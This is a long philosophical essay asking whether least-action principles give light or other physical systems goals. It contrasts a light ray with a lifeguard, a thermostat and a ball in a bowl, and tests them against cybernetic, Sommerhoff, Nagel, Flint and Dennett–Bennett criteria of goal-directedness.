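### Least action as a constraint

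Glick wants to keep least action as a genuine explanation without bringing purposes back into physics. He draws on Marc Lange's *Because Without Cause* (2016), which argues that some explanations show that a result had to happen, whatever its causes were. In Lange's best-known example, a mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, and she would fail however she went about it.

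Lange thinks that conservation of energy may explain things in a similar way. The law is a constraint on what forces there could be if energy would still be conserved under different forces, and a coincidence if each actual force just happens to conserve it. The test is resilience, meaning whether we would expect the principle to hold even if the laws of motion were different. Lange remarks that people have more often taken least action for a coincidence than for a constraint. Glick argues that least action passes the test, at least outside quantum theory, because it survived when relativity replaced Newton's laws, a survival that Planck considered the principle's most brilliant achievement.

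That survival is less impressive than it sounds, because physicists can change the action to fit each new law. In relativity the action is no longer kinetic minus potential energy, and Feynman told his students that physicists have to find the right action for each case by trial and error. However, the principle still rules out the many conceivable laws that fail Helmholtz's conditions.

On Glick's view, the ball rises 5 metres because, given that it leaves the hand and returns two seconds later, only that motion satisfies the constraint of stationary action. This explanation cites no earlier cause, but it isn't teleological in the familiar sense either, because the ball isn't heading for a state that is good for it and both ends of its path are premises of the explanation. Stationary action is a feature of the whole history, not a state the ball could reach. Conservation laws also restrict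 whole histories, and hardly anyone thinks a planet is trying to keep its energy constant.

Glick leaves open a broader sense of "teleology" that would cover constraints of this kind, and Leibniz would probably have welcomed it. But this broader sense gives little support to the intentional stance, because Dennett's method has to allow for mistakes and a ball cannot break the constraint by mistake.

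### Lifeguards have mechanisms too

If a complete mechanistic explanation were enough to rule out a goal, a lifeguard would have no goals either. Her brain obeys the laws of physics. When she sees a swimmer in trouble, light from the water reaches her retina, neurons fire and her muscles contract. The future rescue doesn't cause any of this. She would run just as hard towards a buoy that she mistook for a swimmer, even though no rescue would follow.

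The four-step argument applies to her almost word for word. In principle, we can derive her run from the behaviour of her neurons, so we should regard it as a consequence of that behaviour. No neuron wants to save anyone, so her run has nothing to do with wanting to save anyone. Some philosophers would accept this and deny that people have goals at all, but then the argument isn't specific to light or least action. Everyone else needs Glick's point about derived principles to resist the conclusion. Where she enters the water depends on where she thinks the swimmer is, even though neurons produce that dependence.

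Learning the mechanism can also correct our description of a goal without showing that there is no goal. If a dog follows Perruchet and Gallego's moment-to-moment rule, it isn't trying to minimise its total time, but it still wants the ball. The rule gives a simpler account of what the dog is trying to do.

Huygens's mechanism explains light's path without any such goal. The wave spreads to every point it can reach, and nothing in it represents where the observer is or how much time a route would save. If we could trace the mechanism in the lifeguard's brain, however, we would expect to find states that change with where she thinks the swimmer is. If someone shouts that the swimmer has drifted left, those states change and so does her route. A full account of them would explain how she pursues the rescue, just as a chess program's instructions explain how the computer plays to win.

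The ray and the lifeguard both have a mechanism, so the kind of mechanism is what matters. On Bennett's view, a goal explanation is genuine only if no single mechanical explanation covers the same cases, which would also separate the two. An ant colony is harder to classify, because its pheromone records the trail even though no ant has to compare routes.

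## Whether the endpoint is the system's own target

Huygens's wavelets carry no information about where the light will end up, but Fermat's principle refers to the path's endpoint, because "the quickest path" is meaningless without one. The endpoint is therefore the natural place to look for a goal in the principle.

### Who chooses the endpoint

A variational principle compares paths that share both ends, but it doesn't supply either end. A student using Fermat's principle first chooses points A and B, then works out the route between them. In *Between Laws and Models*, Butterfield (2004) states the older form of least action, which compares paths of the same energy, and explicitly lists among its premises that the particle later passes through the endpoint. The principle then gives the particle's route, but it can't explain why the particle reaches the endpoint, because that is one of the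 premises.

Physicists can also choose what to hold fixed. In the older form, they fix the energy and let the arrival time vary from path to path. In Hamilton's form, which was used for the thrown ball, they fix the arrival time and let the energy vary. The same throw satisfies both, so only one of the two descriptions requires the ball to arrive at a set time.

Whoever describes the flight can also choose a different endpoint. The ball leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, and its height after *t* seconds is 10*t* − 5*t*² metres, so it returns to the hand after two seconds. The action is stationary for the whole flight, but it is also stationary for the part that ends 3.75 metres up, 1.5 seconds after the throw, and for the part that ends 3.2 metres up, a tenth of a second later. If being an endpoint were enough to make something a goal, the ball would have a different goal at every moment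 of its flight.

Butterfield's argument against final causes is mathematical. In the cases he considers, the action principle is equivalent to equations that, like Newton's, give accelerations. A starting position and a starting velocity for each coordinate then determine the whole motion, including where it ends. For the ball, a starting height of 0 and a starting speed of 10 give a height of 10*t* − 5*t*² at time *t*, which is 0 when *t* = 2. The ball's return to the hand is a result of this calculation, whereas it was a premise in the action principle.

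Butterfield calls this a strong reason to reject final causes, but he claims only that the reading in terms of efficient causes is "surely just as good", a claim Leibniz could have accepted.

The deciding argument against treating the endpoint as the system's own target is that endpoints don't always determine a motion. A frictionless weight on a spring with a period of two seconds returns to its resting point one second after leaving it, whatever its initial speed. Infinitely many motions therefore start at the resting point and are back there a second later, but none is 10 centimetres away by then. The starting position and velocity, by contrast, always pick out exactly one motion. It is hard to see how an endpoint could determine where the weight goes if some endpoints are compatible with every starting speed and others with none.

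Glick similarly argues that saying a ray of light had to bend at the surface in order to reach B suggests that B is special, which it needn't be. He considers the reply that each point along the ray is a small goal, the best place to be on the way to B. He answers that these points are best only in relation to B, which has no value in itself. That won't satisfy everyone, since a heat-seeking missile has a target that isn't good for it either. But the missile turns when its target turns, and we can check whether light does the same.

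### Moving the swimmer

In the original problem, with the swimmer 60 metres along the shore, the lifeguard's best entry point was 53.3 metres along. Suppose a ray of light travelled at her speeds on sand and in water, and left her starting point when she did and in the same direction, at 60.6° to a line straight down the beach to the water. It would cross the waterline at the same point and reach the swimmer at the same time.

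If the swimmer is 20 metres further along, at 80 metres instead of 60, the quickest route enters the water at about 72.9 metres. A lifeguard who can see the swimmer therefore sets off at 67.6° and arrives after 33.7 seconds. A ray already on its way at the old angle still crosses at 53.3 metres, passes through the swimmer's old position and misses the swimmer by 20 metres.

Suppose instead that the lifeguard learns of the move only when she reaches the water at 53.3 metres. Her best choice then is to run another 19 metres along the edge before swimming, and she arrives after 34.0 seconds. Her path now has a corner that a ray wouldn't have, and it isn't the quickest path between its two ends. It is still much better evidence that she is trying to reach the swimmer than her perfect path was, because she could have taken the perfect path by a lucky guess.

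The result is similar if the target stays put and the water changes. Suppose the swimmer is back at 60 metres and speed in the water is halved, perhaps because the lifeguard has to tow a float. If she knows this, she enters the water at about 56.7 metres and still reaches the swimmer, though later. The ray, sent at 60.6° as before, still enters at 53.3 metres but bends more sharply, and is about 3.4 metres short of the swimmer when it is 30 metres out.

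The ray obeys Fermat's principle throughout. No path would have brought it sooner to the spot 3.4 metres short, and it would have obeyed the principle just as well on its way to any other spot. A lifeguard who ran with her eyes shut would miss too, so the test depends on what she can find out as well as on what she wants. Unlike the ray, though, she could get information and act on it.

A defender can object that a lamp shines in every direction, so its light reaches the swimmer by the quickest path wherever the swimmer is. A ray leaving at 67.6° reaches the swimmer's new position, and in the case of the slower water, a ray leaving at 62.1° reaches the old one. That is true, but the ray at 67.6° was already crossing that patch of sea before the swimmer got there. When the swimmer moved, the light stayed the same and we started considering a different ray.

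A light ray's arrival at a point doesn't show that the point was its goal. Suppose a thousand blindfolded people ran from the lifeguard's starting point in different directions, each turning at the water according to Snell's law. Wherever the swimmer was, someone would pass close by, but nobody would conclude that this person had been looking for the swimmer. Attributing the goal to the whole light wave instead of a single ray doesn't help, because the wave also reaches every part of the sea where there is no swimmer.

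### Steering by error

In 1943 a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer tried to say in general terms what the lifeguard has that the ray lacks. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of wartime work by two of them, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work got Wiener thinking about purpose.

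Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no such final condition. People use guns for a purpose, but a gun will also fire at random. A torpedo that seeks its target has the purpose built in. The difference is *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Rosenblueth and his colleagues reserve "teleological" for behaviour controlled by such feedback, and drop the old idea that a later event causes an earlier one.

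A thermostat passes easily, since it compares the room's temperature with its setting and switches the heating accordingly. A lifeguard who keeps looking up also passes. The light ray fails, because nothing travels to it from the swimmer. A snake's strike is harder to classify, because the snake sees the frog beforehand but strikes too fast to correct its movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues count the strike as purposeful without feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time.

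A ball in a bowl is controlled by error in the mathematical sense, because the slope pushes it back harder the further it is from the bottom. Rosenblueth and colleagues still don't count its motion as purposeful, because they require purposeful behaviour to be *active*, meaning that the thing itself supplies the energy. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the rising air supplies the energy. By that rule, a vulture gliding down to a carcass has no purpose, so the rule seems to be more about where the energy comes from than about goals.

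Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) offers a criterion that doesn't mention signals or energy. He called it *directive correlation*. Let *c* be some earlier event, such as a current that carries the swimmer along the shore. It affects the circumstances, *E*(*c*), here the swimmer's position, and also the response, *R*(*c*), here the lifeguard's route. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances if, over a whole range of values of *c*,

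*E*(*c*) and *R*(*c*) together bring about the outcome *G*,

while mismatched pairs do not. If there is no current, the swimmer is at 60 metres and the lifeguard's route enters the water at 53.3. If the current carries the swimmer 20 metres, the figures are 80 and 72.9. Each route reaches the swimmer in its own case and misses in the other.

The ray fails this test because *R* stays the same whatever the current does. A thermostat set to 20° passes. A house loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, so when the temperature outside falls from 10° to 0° the house needs twice as much heating, and the thermostat makes the heater supply it. The ball is again a problem, because it passes too. A knock moves it to one side of the bowl and the slope on that side pushes it back, so it returns to the bottom after a whole range of knocks. The cyberneticist W.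 Ross Ashby evidently saw how close directive correlation is to equilibrium, because the index to his journal lists a 1961 entry, under *Directive correlation*, on getting to it from "simple equilibrium".

### The trouble with the ball

Ernest Nagel, who favoured the approach of Sommerhoff and Wiener, used persistence and plasticity as tests of goal-directedness. McDonough could attribute both to light only by taking the ray's endpoint as given. Without that assumption, an ordinary ray has neither. If a tilted pane of glass shifts it sideways, it continues along a parallel line and doesn't return to its original one.

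A lens is an apparent exception, since it brings rays from many starting points to one focus. The shape of the glass explains this convergence, and the person who ground the lens chose the shape. All the routes through the lens to the focus take the same time, so light shows plasticity exactly where no route is quicker than its neighbours.

The thermostat and the lifeguard have both features, and so does the ball. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Almost anything that settles down will count as goal-directed, including a pendulum coming to rest. As Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, recounts, Nagel added his independence condition to exclude such things, and Bedau tries out one reading of it after another:

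- If the system needs two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature passes.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore it, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath passes.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the magnet no longer helps, but the condition now rules out the kidneys and muscles that keep the water content of a mammal's blood steady, which is Bedau's model of a real goal.
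- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring ones, nearly every working goal-directed system fails, because balancing disturbances is what such a system does.

Nagel's last version allows the balance as long as the system's own structure brings it about. His example is the governor on a steam engine, whose spinning arms regulate the engine's speed. When the governor is detached from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any speed. Bedau replies that if one smashes the bowl, nothing returns the marble to the middle. The bowl's structure therefore brings about the balance too, so the marble again counts as goal-directed.

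One response is that a system has a goal only if somebody takes an interest in where it ends up. Bedau objects that there must be undiscovered creatures whose goals interest nobody, and that caring about a marble doesn't give the marble a goal. He concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work and that goals involve value. His counterexamples are convincing against Nagel, but they don't show that every descriptive condition proposed in the future must fail.

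Nagel himself thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes had any objective basis. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes him on falling bodies and rising smoke, which people classed as goal-directed until they learned more physics. Nagel also knew that variational principles let physicists describe mechanics in teleological language. Tegmark treats this as a sign that goals exist even in basic physics, but Nagel saw it as a reason to think that such language doesn't make biology special.

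### Accepting the ball

Other writers count the ball as goal-directed and look for differences of degree. Babcock and McShea hold in *Agency as Internal Control* that a thing is goal-directed when a larger structure around it, which they call a field, guides it persistently and plastically. A dung beetle, for example, leaves the dung pile in a straight line, over stones and through grass, by steering with the polarised light in the sky. Beetles with small shields over their heads can't find their way off the pile. The beetle needs its nerves to steer, but the information about which way to go comes only from the sky.

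On this view a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. The same is presumably true of the ball in the bowl. A ray in uniform water has no field to correct it, but a ray in a glass fibre whose refractive index is highest along the centre keeps bending back towards the middle, so it would also be minimally goal-directed. Babcock and McShea distinguish having a goal from *agency*, which requires the guiding field to lie inside the thing that acts. A lifeguard meets this requirement because her wants guide her muscles from within. A heated house, taken as a whole, contains both its thermostat and the air that guides the thermostat, so it might have a little agency, as Babcock and McShea say a hurricane does.

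Their example of a swimmer caught in a rip current shows how much the theory's goals differ from desires. The current carries the swimmer out to sea, so the swimmer's path counts as goal-directed, away from the shore, even if the swimmer is struggling to get back. The theory gives the direction of travel correctly, but anyone taking the intentional stance would ascribe the opposite goal.

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, also counts a ball in a valley as an *optimising system*. He defines this as a system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. A team of builders with a blueprint qualifies too, because they will rebuild a wall that somebody knocks down overnight. A satellite doesn't, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit.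 Nor does a ray of light, because it doesn't return to its original path after being deflected.

Flint's definition has a consequence that is awkward for the argument from physics. Let *x* be a ball's position, *v* its speed and *f*(*x*, *v*) its acceleration. Draw a graph of *v* against *x*, and mark a small patch of area *A* on it to stand for a range of starting conditions. As time passes, every point in the patch moves, and the area changes at the rate

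(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = ∂*v*/∂*x* + ∂*f*/∂*v* = ∂*f*/∂*v*

since *v* and *x* are separate coordinates. Without friction, *f* depends only on position, so the area never changes. The patch may stretch and bend, but it can't shrink to a small target. With friction of −*cv* it does shrink:

*A*(*t*) = *A*(0) *e*^(−*ct*)

If *c* is 1 per second, less than 1% of the area remains after five seconds.

The condition that keeps the area constant, ∂*f*/∂*v* = 0, is also the first of Helmholtz's conditions for a law to come from an action. So a ball that obeys an ordinary principle of least action never settles and is not an optimising system. A ball that settles can obey a least-action principle only if we weight the action so that later moments count for more. If we include the molecules of the air and the bowl, the ordinary principle holds again, but the molecules' possible states widen as the ball's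 narrow, so the states of the whole system no longer converge on anything. This is compatible with the view of Flint, who considers the universe at best an extremely weak optimising system because most of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder.

The ball, with friction included, therefore still counts as an optimising system, as the builders do. *Defining optimization*, by Dovetail, a group that researches the foundations of agency, calls such cases "boring optimization". Elsewhere Dovetail says that agents differ from a ball rolling into a valley because they are "trying", but this uses the term that needs explaining.

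Flint proposes a more useful property, *retargetability*. A system is retargetable if a tiny change to it can give it a new target that it reaches just as well as the old one. Changing a few bits in a robot's memory will make it push the ball to the top of the valley instead of the bottom, whereas retargeting the ball alone would require reshaping the valley. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature, and a shout will send the lifeguard to a different swimmer. Retargetability comes in degrees. A tree can regrow from a stump, but it has little retargetability because changing its target would require altering the genes in all its cells.

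| Criterion | Ray in uniform materials | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | no | no, because passive | yes | yes |
| Directive correlation (Sommerhoff) | no | yes, unless the variables must be independent | yes | yes |
| Persistence and plasticity (Nagel) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Guidance by a field (Babcock and McShea) | no | minimal | yes | yes, with agency |
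| Optimising system (Flint) | no | yes, with friction | yes | yes |
| Easy to retarget (Flint) | no | no | yes | yes |

The light ray is supposed to be the best evidence that goals are rooted in physics, but it meets none of the criteria in the table. The ball meets at least one, though this is due to friction and the shape of the bowl.

### Goals that nobody reaches

Suppose the lifeguard gets cramp ten metres from the swimmer and has to turn back. She was still trying to reach the swimmer, which is a problem for defining a goal as the place where a system ends up. The usual fix is to define it as the place where the system *tends* to end up, since on most days she would reach the swimmer. But someone too weak ever to swim 30 metres may still try to, despite having no such tendency.

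A faulty thermostat raises a similar problem. If its sensor reads three degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20° will persistently hold the room at 17°, whatever the starting temperature. If we judge by the outcome, the thermostat's goal is 17° and it isn't faulty. Bedau makes the same objection about defective systems in general.

The feedback account handles failure better because it defines a purpose by what steers the behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but overcorrects, swinging further to each side until it misses altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it lifts a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. The goal is clear in both cases, even though neither the machine nor the patient reaches it.

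But their account still needs a real object to send the signals. When the lifeguard mistakes a buoy for a swimmer, the only signals come from the buoy. By their definition the buoy is her goal, even though she wants to reach a swimmer.

Some recent accounts make failure part of the definition of goal-directed behaviour. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, start from the idea that an explanation by goals must allow for error. They require the behaviour to begin as an action towards a goal, adapt to disturbances along the way, and end in a way that makes sense in terms of the goal, whether by registering success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up coherently. A lifeguard who discovers the buoy and turns back has met all three requirements. A ball that lodges against a pebble halfway down the bowl has only reached another equilibrium, and nothing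 in the ball distinguishes this equilibrium from the one at the bottom.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mistakes in action* how an organism can go wrong without having thoughts about its goal. Blood has to clot when a vessel is injured, but no cell detects injury as such. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood. Hill and colleagues call such a trigger a *marker*. Mistakes and mimicry are possible because different things can share a marker. Clots sometimes form where they shouldn't and block an artery.

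When the ray passed 3.4 metres from the swimmer, it missed only a point that we had chosen. The lifeguard's equivalent of the marker is a shape in the water that looks like a swimmer, but we would also say that she had a false belief.

Markers don't help identify impossible goals. For centuries inventors tried to build a machine that would run for ever without fuel. They corrected designs that failed, and some gave up. No starting point leads to such a machine, and none has ever existed to send a signal or leave a marker. To say what these inventors were aiming at, we have to describe the machine as they imagined it.

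## What the intentional stance needs beyond an optimal path

The intentional stance can account for the inventors of perpetual-motion machines because it involves attributing beliefs as well as desires. But anyone can attribute beliefs and desires to anything, including a ray of light, so Dennett needed a way to tell when doing so is useful.

### The lectern and the lightning

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. He then considered treating a lectern as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this successful prediction were enough to make the lectern a believer, everything would be a believer.

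Dennett answered that the stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we picked its beliefs and desires to fit. We could equally have said that it wants to leave but thinks the door is locked, and nothing the lectern does would favour one explanation over the other. With a chess computer, we attribute beliefs and desires before we see the move, and the move may prove us wrong.

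The same lecture contains an example much closer to the light ray. An electrician once told Dennett how to protect an underground water pump from lightning. He said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes "gets tricked into taking second-best paths", so one should make a better path more obvious to it. Dennett was repeating the electrician's words, not claiming that lightning has goals. The example comes at the end of a list that also includes people, clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". Dennett called the list a motley assortment of serious attributions, useful metaphors and perhaps "outright frauds". He declined to sort the real believers from the rest, and remarked only that the strategy works at least a little even in the worst cases.

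The electrician's story is more useful than the lectern's, because we can infer from it that we should install a conductor. It even allows for the lightning to make a kind of mistake, but physics explains the mistake without supposing that the lightning was tricked. A lightning channel usually grows down from the cloud in steps, and each step depends on the electric field around the channel's tip. The channel may therefore be well down one route before a better conductor on the ground has any effect on it. An engineer who knows this can also work out how tall the conductor has to be, which we can't learn from the electrician's story.

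The intentional stance also works better on a light ray than on the lectern, since supposing that the ray wants to save time helps us predict its path. But only the desire helps. A ray can't be mistaken about the water, so we could replace "what the ray believes about the water" with "how fast light travels in water" and make the same predictions. The same replacement fails for the people who traced routes across a desert on a touch screen, because they misapplied a rule about straight lines.

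Dennett wrote in 1971 that the intentional stance should be useful when we have reason to assume that a system is optimally designed and when we doubt that we can predict its behaviour from its program or its physics. We have no such doubt about an ordinary light ray, because we can predict its path from Snell's law, a single line of trigonometry.

### What a thermostat's beliefs are about

The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern, since it does something. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but he pointed out that it has no concept of heat or of boilers. With a different sensor and switch, the same device would control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. The most we can say is that it believes some *A* is too *F*, and does *K* about it.

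Dennett next imagined a thermostat with an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to conclude that the weather is probably cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to find any other job that the device could do unchanged, until in practice only one interpretation of its internal states is left. Dennett saw no single point in this process at which real beliefs appear.

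Like the plain thermostat, the equation that applies to both the lifeguard and light is not tied to any one subject. It fits travel times on a beach, the crests of a light wave and the height of a heap of sand. The lifeguard's beliefs are about one particular swimmer because she is connected to him in many ways. She can see and hear him, and she would notice if he waved or went under.

### The Martian and the bar code

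The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, including the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance, would no more need the intentional stance for us than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. If needing the stance is what makes something a believer, then whether people are believers or mere mechanisms depends on whether a human or a Martian is observing them.

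Dennett replied that we can choose whether to take the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose a Martian watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predicts every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. The broker could have placed the order with countless other movements, or a different broker could have placed it, and the market would have reacted the same way. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern.

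In another example, a human and a Martian compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. From her side of the conversation, the human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way. Dennett thought the human's success would look like magic to anyone without the intentional stance.

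McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, point out that predicting a rock's descent would look just as magical. If a line is painted halfway down a rugged slope, a human who sees nothing that could stop the rock expects it to reach the bottom, and so predicts that it will cross the line. A Martian who can only calculate the path bounce by bounce would be amazed that this works. Much the same objection applies to the broker example, since a rock can also reach the bottom in countless ways. Dennett's better point about the broker is that at certain junctures, what people do next depends on whether they hold a particular belief, however much they differ in other respects. The rock reaches no such juncture on its way down.

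Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tried to make "real pattern" precise. He printed frames of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, like a bar code, and let random errors spoil some of the dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A cheaper way is to send the rule, which is short, and then the exceptions. If a fraction *p* of the dots is wrong, information theory puts the cost of the exceptions, with the best possible code, at about

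900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has found that description. For 900 dots, specifying which ones depart from the pattern takes about 73 bits if one in a hundred is wrong, and about 730 if a quarter are, which is still shorter than the 900-bit record. If half are wrong, it takes all 900 bits, and the pattern has gone.

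He then applied the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and all update at once. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. In principle, a computer built from perhaps ten trillion of these cells could play chess. An observer who knows only the rule can predict the grid perfectly, but has to calculate trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. If she realises that the grid is playing chess, she can guess the next move in her head with far less work, though she will sometimes be wrong because the program may play badly.

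A ray's path easily passes the test for a real pattern, and so does a planet's orbit. But Dennett didn't think that every real pattern involves beliefs. He distinguished the regularities of planets from those that last because selection favours good design, and he counted rules of thought among the second kind. His criterion also lets us compare descriptions of the ray. On a map, Fermat's principle gives the path from four numbers, two for the starting point and two for the endpoint. Snell's law gives the same path from the starting point, the starting direction and the travel time, which are also four numbers. The goal description is therefore no shorter than the physical one. But for the lifeguard, "she goes to people in trouble" covers a whole summer of rescues, and a description of her molecules that did the same would be unimaginably long.

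### Bennett's unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett turned this kind of difference into a requirement, the *unity condition*. We may explain a set of episodes by a goal only if the goal unites them and no single mechanism does. He thought we need some such justification because chemical explanations are deeper and more precise than explanations by wants. He would have been disappointed if the best justification for talking about beliefs and desires were that we often don't know the chemistry.

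We can say that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, but we can also say that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. The second statement covers all the same events without mentioning a goal, so Bennett concluded that the goal account is false.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, contrasted two animals. One lives in water and, whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical, waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. This gets it food, but a simple trigger explains everything it does, so we have no reason to say that it wants food or thinks that waving will bring some. The other animal gets food by running, digging, climbing, swimming or keeping still, in response to all sorts of sights, smells and sounds. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these occasions, but each time the animal had evidence that something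 it could do would bring it food, and did that thing. We can predict that it will go after a rabbit *somehow*, and we couldn't state that prediction as simply by listing its muscles and nerves.

Bennett also allowed for mistakes. An animal that snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark isn't in a situation where snapping will bring food. So he required only that the situation be similar, given the animal's senses, to ones where there is food to get.

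The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's account, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be trying to catch them. Bennett accepted this if the creature also responds to only one kind of stimulus, and thought most people would agree. If they learned that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explains how a chameleon catches flies, they would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals when somebody discovers a mechanism. Bennett replied that an animal's goals depend on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know about it.

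Light leaves a mirror at the angle at which it arrived, but it follows a different rule when it enters a pond. Both rules follow from Fermat's principle of least time, which requires that sin α/*v*₁ = sin β/*v*₂, where α and β are the angles between the light's path and the perpendicular to the surface, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are its speeds before and after it meets the surface. The speeds are equal in reflection, so the angles are equal too, while for light entering the pond the speeds differ and the condition is Snell's law. In 1662 Fermat could reasonably have said that his principle united facts that no known mechanism united.

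Huygens's construction also groups reflection and refraction together. When a wave crest meets a mirror, the wavelets spread back into the air at the same speed as the crest arrived, so the two triangles in the construction match and the angles of incidence and reflection are equal. When a crest enters water, the wavelets travel more slowly, so the angles differ. Only the speed has changed, and Bennett counts cases that differ only in the values of a few such parameters as one mechanism. By his standard, then, light never had the goal of saving time, even before anyone knew how light worked.

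Bennett's condition concerns the varied behaviour of one system and requires a single goal throughout, so a defender cannot meet it by pointing out that variational principles also cover sound waves and moving bodies. A sound wave and a light ray are two systems. Physicists also change the action to suit each law, so these cases share a form of equation rather than a goal.

Someone could also use the condition against the lifeguard, since the laws of physics govern everything she does. But those laws don't distinguish her rescues from her sunbathing, whereas Snell's law covers exactly the same bends as the least-time principle.

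The condition is stricter about animals than one might expect. Over 35 throws from the beach, the corgi Elvis saw much the same thing each time and responded with much the same run and swim, so Bennett would find little evidence of a goal, however close Elvis came to the best path. The throw from the water is better evidence because Elvis got to the stick in a different way, by swimming to land first.

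It isn't always clear what counts as one mechanism. A chess computer may choose every move with a short search routine, which sounds like a single mechanism, yet no simple rule links the board position to the move. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, which helps with animals of middling complexity but doesn't show how to count mechanisms in a computer.

He also saw that unity isn't enough to explain anything. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, each for its own reason, and by coincidence they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. The ward system unites his hatreds but gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he learns about. An animal might likewise contain many food-getting mechanisms by luck. If they are there because evolution favoured food-getting, or if the animal learns from experience, we can expect it to find food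 in ways we haven't yet seen. We can also predict with complete confidence what light will do in new cases, but that confidence comes from the wave mechanism.

Bennett thought that Dennett should adopt the condition and drop the word "stance", which made Dennett sound more permissive than he was. In his published reply, *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett chose to focus on how evolution bears on explanations that appeal to goals.

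### Goals from the middle of a path

McGregor and Chrisley complain that Dennett defines the intentional stance in terms of belief and then belief in terms of the stance. They set out to derive something like beliefs and goals from physical prediction alone, by imagining an "ultra-scientist" who knows physics but has no notion of wanting or thinking.

They introduce the ultra-scientist with the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists give to children. Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and Anne moves it to another box. When an experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble, young children tend to point to where it is now. The ultra-scientist can't give even this wrong answer, because she doesn't understand "look for".

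In her own experiment, a machine releases a ball bearing down a rugged surface, which channels it into one of two chutes 10 centimetres apart. A blob 1 centimetre across starts each trial at the same place on the floor below. Each trial lasts six seconds. The ultra-scientist learns which chute the ball came out of and when, and the blob's final position and top speed, but not its route. After many trials, she knows that the ball always comes out within five seconds, that the blob is directly under the correct chute by then in more than 90% of trials, and that the blob never exceeds a certain speed.

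A new trial begins, and she wants to know which side of a line between the chutes the blob will be on after three seconds. From the release settings she knows which chute to expect. Suppose, to put in some numbers, that the line runs midway between the chutes and that the blob never exceeds 2 centimetres per second. After three seconds it has at most two seconds left, in which it can cover 4 centimetres. If it is going to be under the chute in time, it must already be within 4 centimetres of it. The line is 5 centimetres from the chute, so the blob must be on the chute's side. At time *t* the argument works if

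2 × (5 − *t*) < 5

that is, after the first two and a half seconds. Before then the blob could be on either side.

McGregor and Chrisley call this *temporal interpolation* and compare it to a boundary-value problem, in which one finds a curve from its two ends and some constraint on what lies between. Finding the thrown ball's path from its start, its end and the condition of stationary action is one such problem. The blob's speed limit is a much looser constraint, so it gives a region rather than an exact path.

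McGregor and Chrisley also show that the reasoning holds under uncertainty. Suppose "left" and "right" releases are equally likely, the ball falls on the expected side 99% of the time, and the blob ends up under the ball 90% of the time. In 1,000 trials there are 500 left releases. After a left release, the blob can go right only if it misses the ball, which happens in at most 100 trials, or if the ball unexpectedly falls on the right, which happens in about 5. So the blob goes left in at least 395 of the 500, or 79%. McGregor and Chrisley allow 10 unexpected falls and get 78%.

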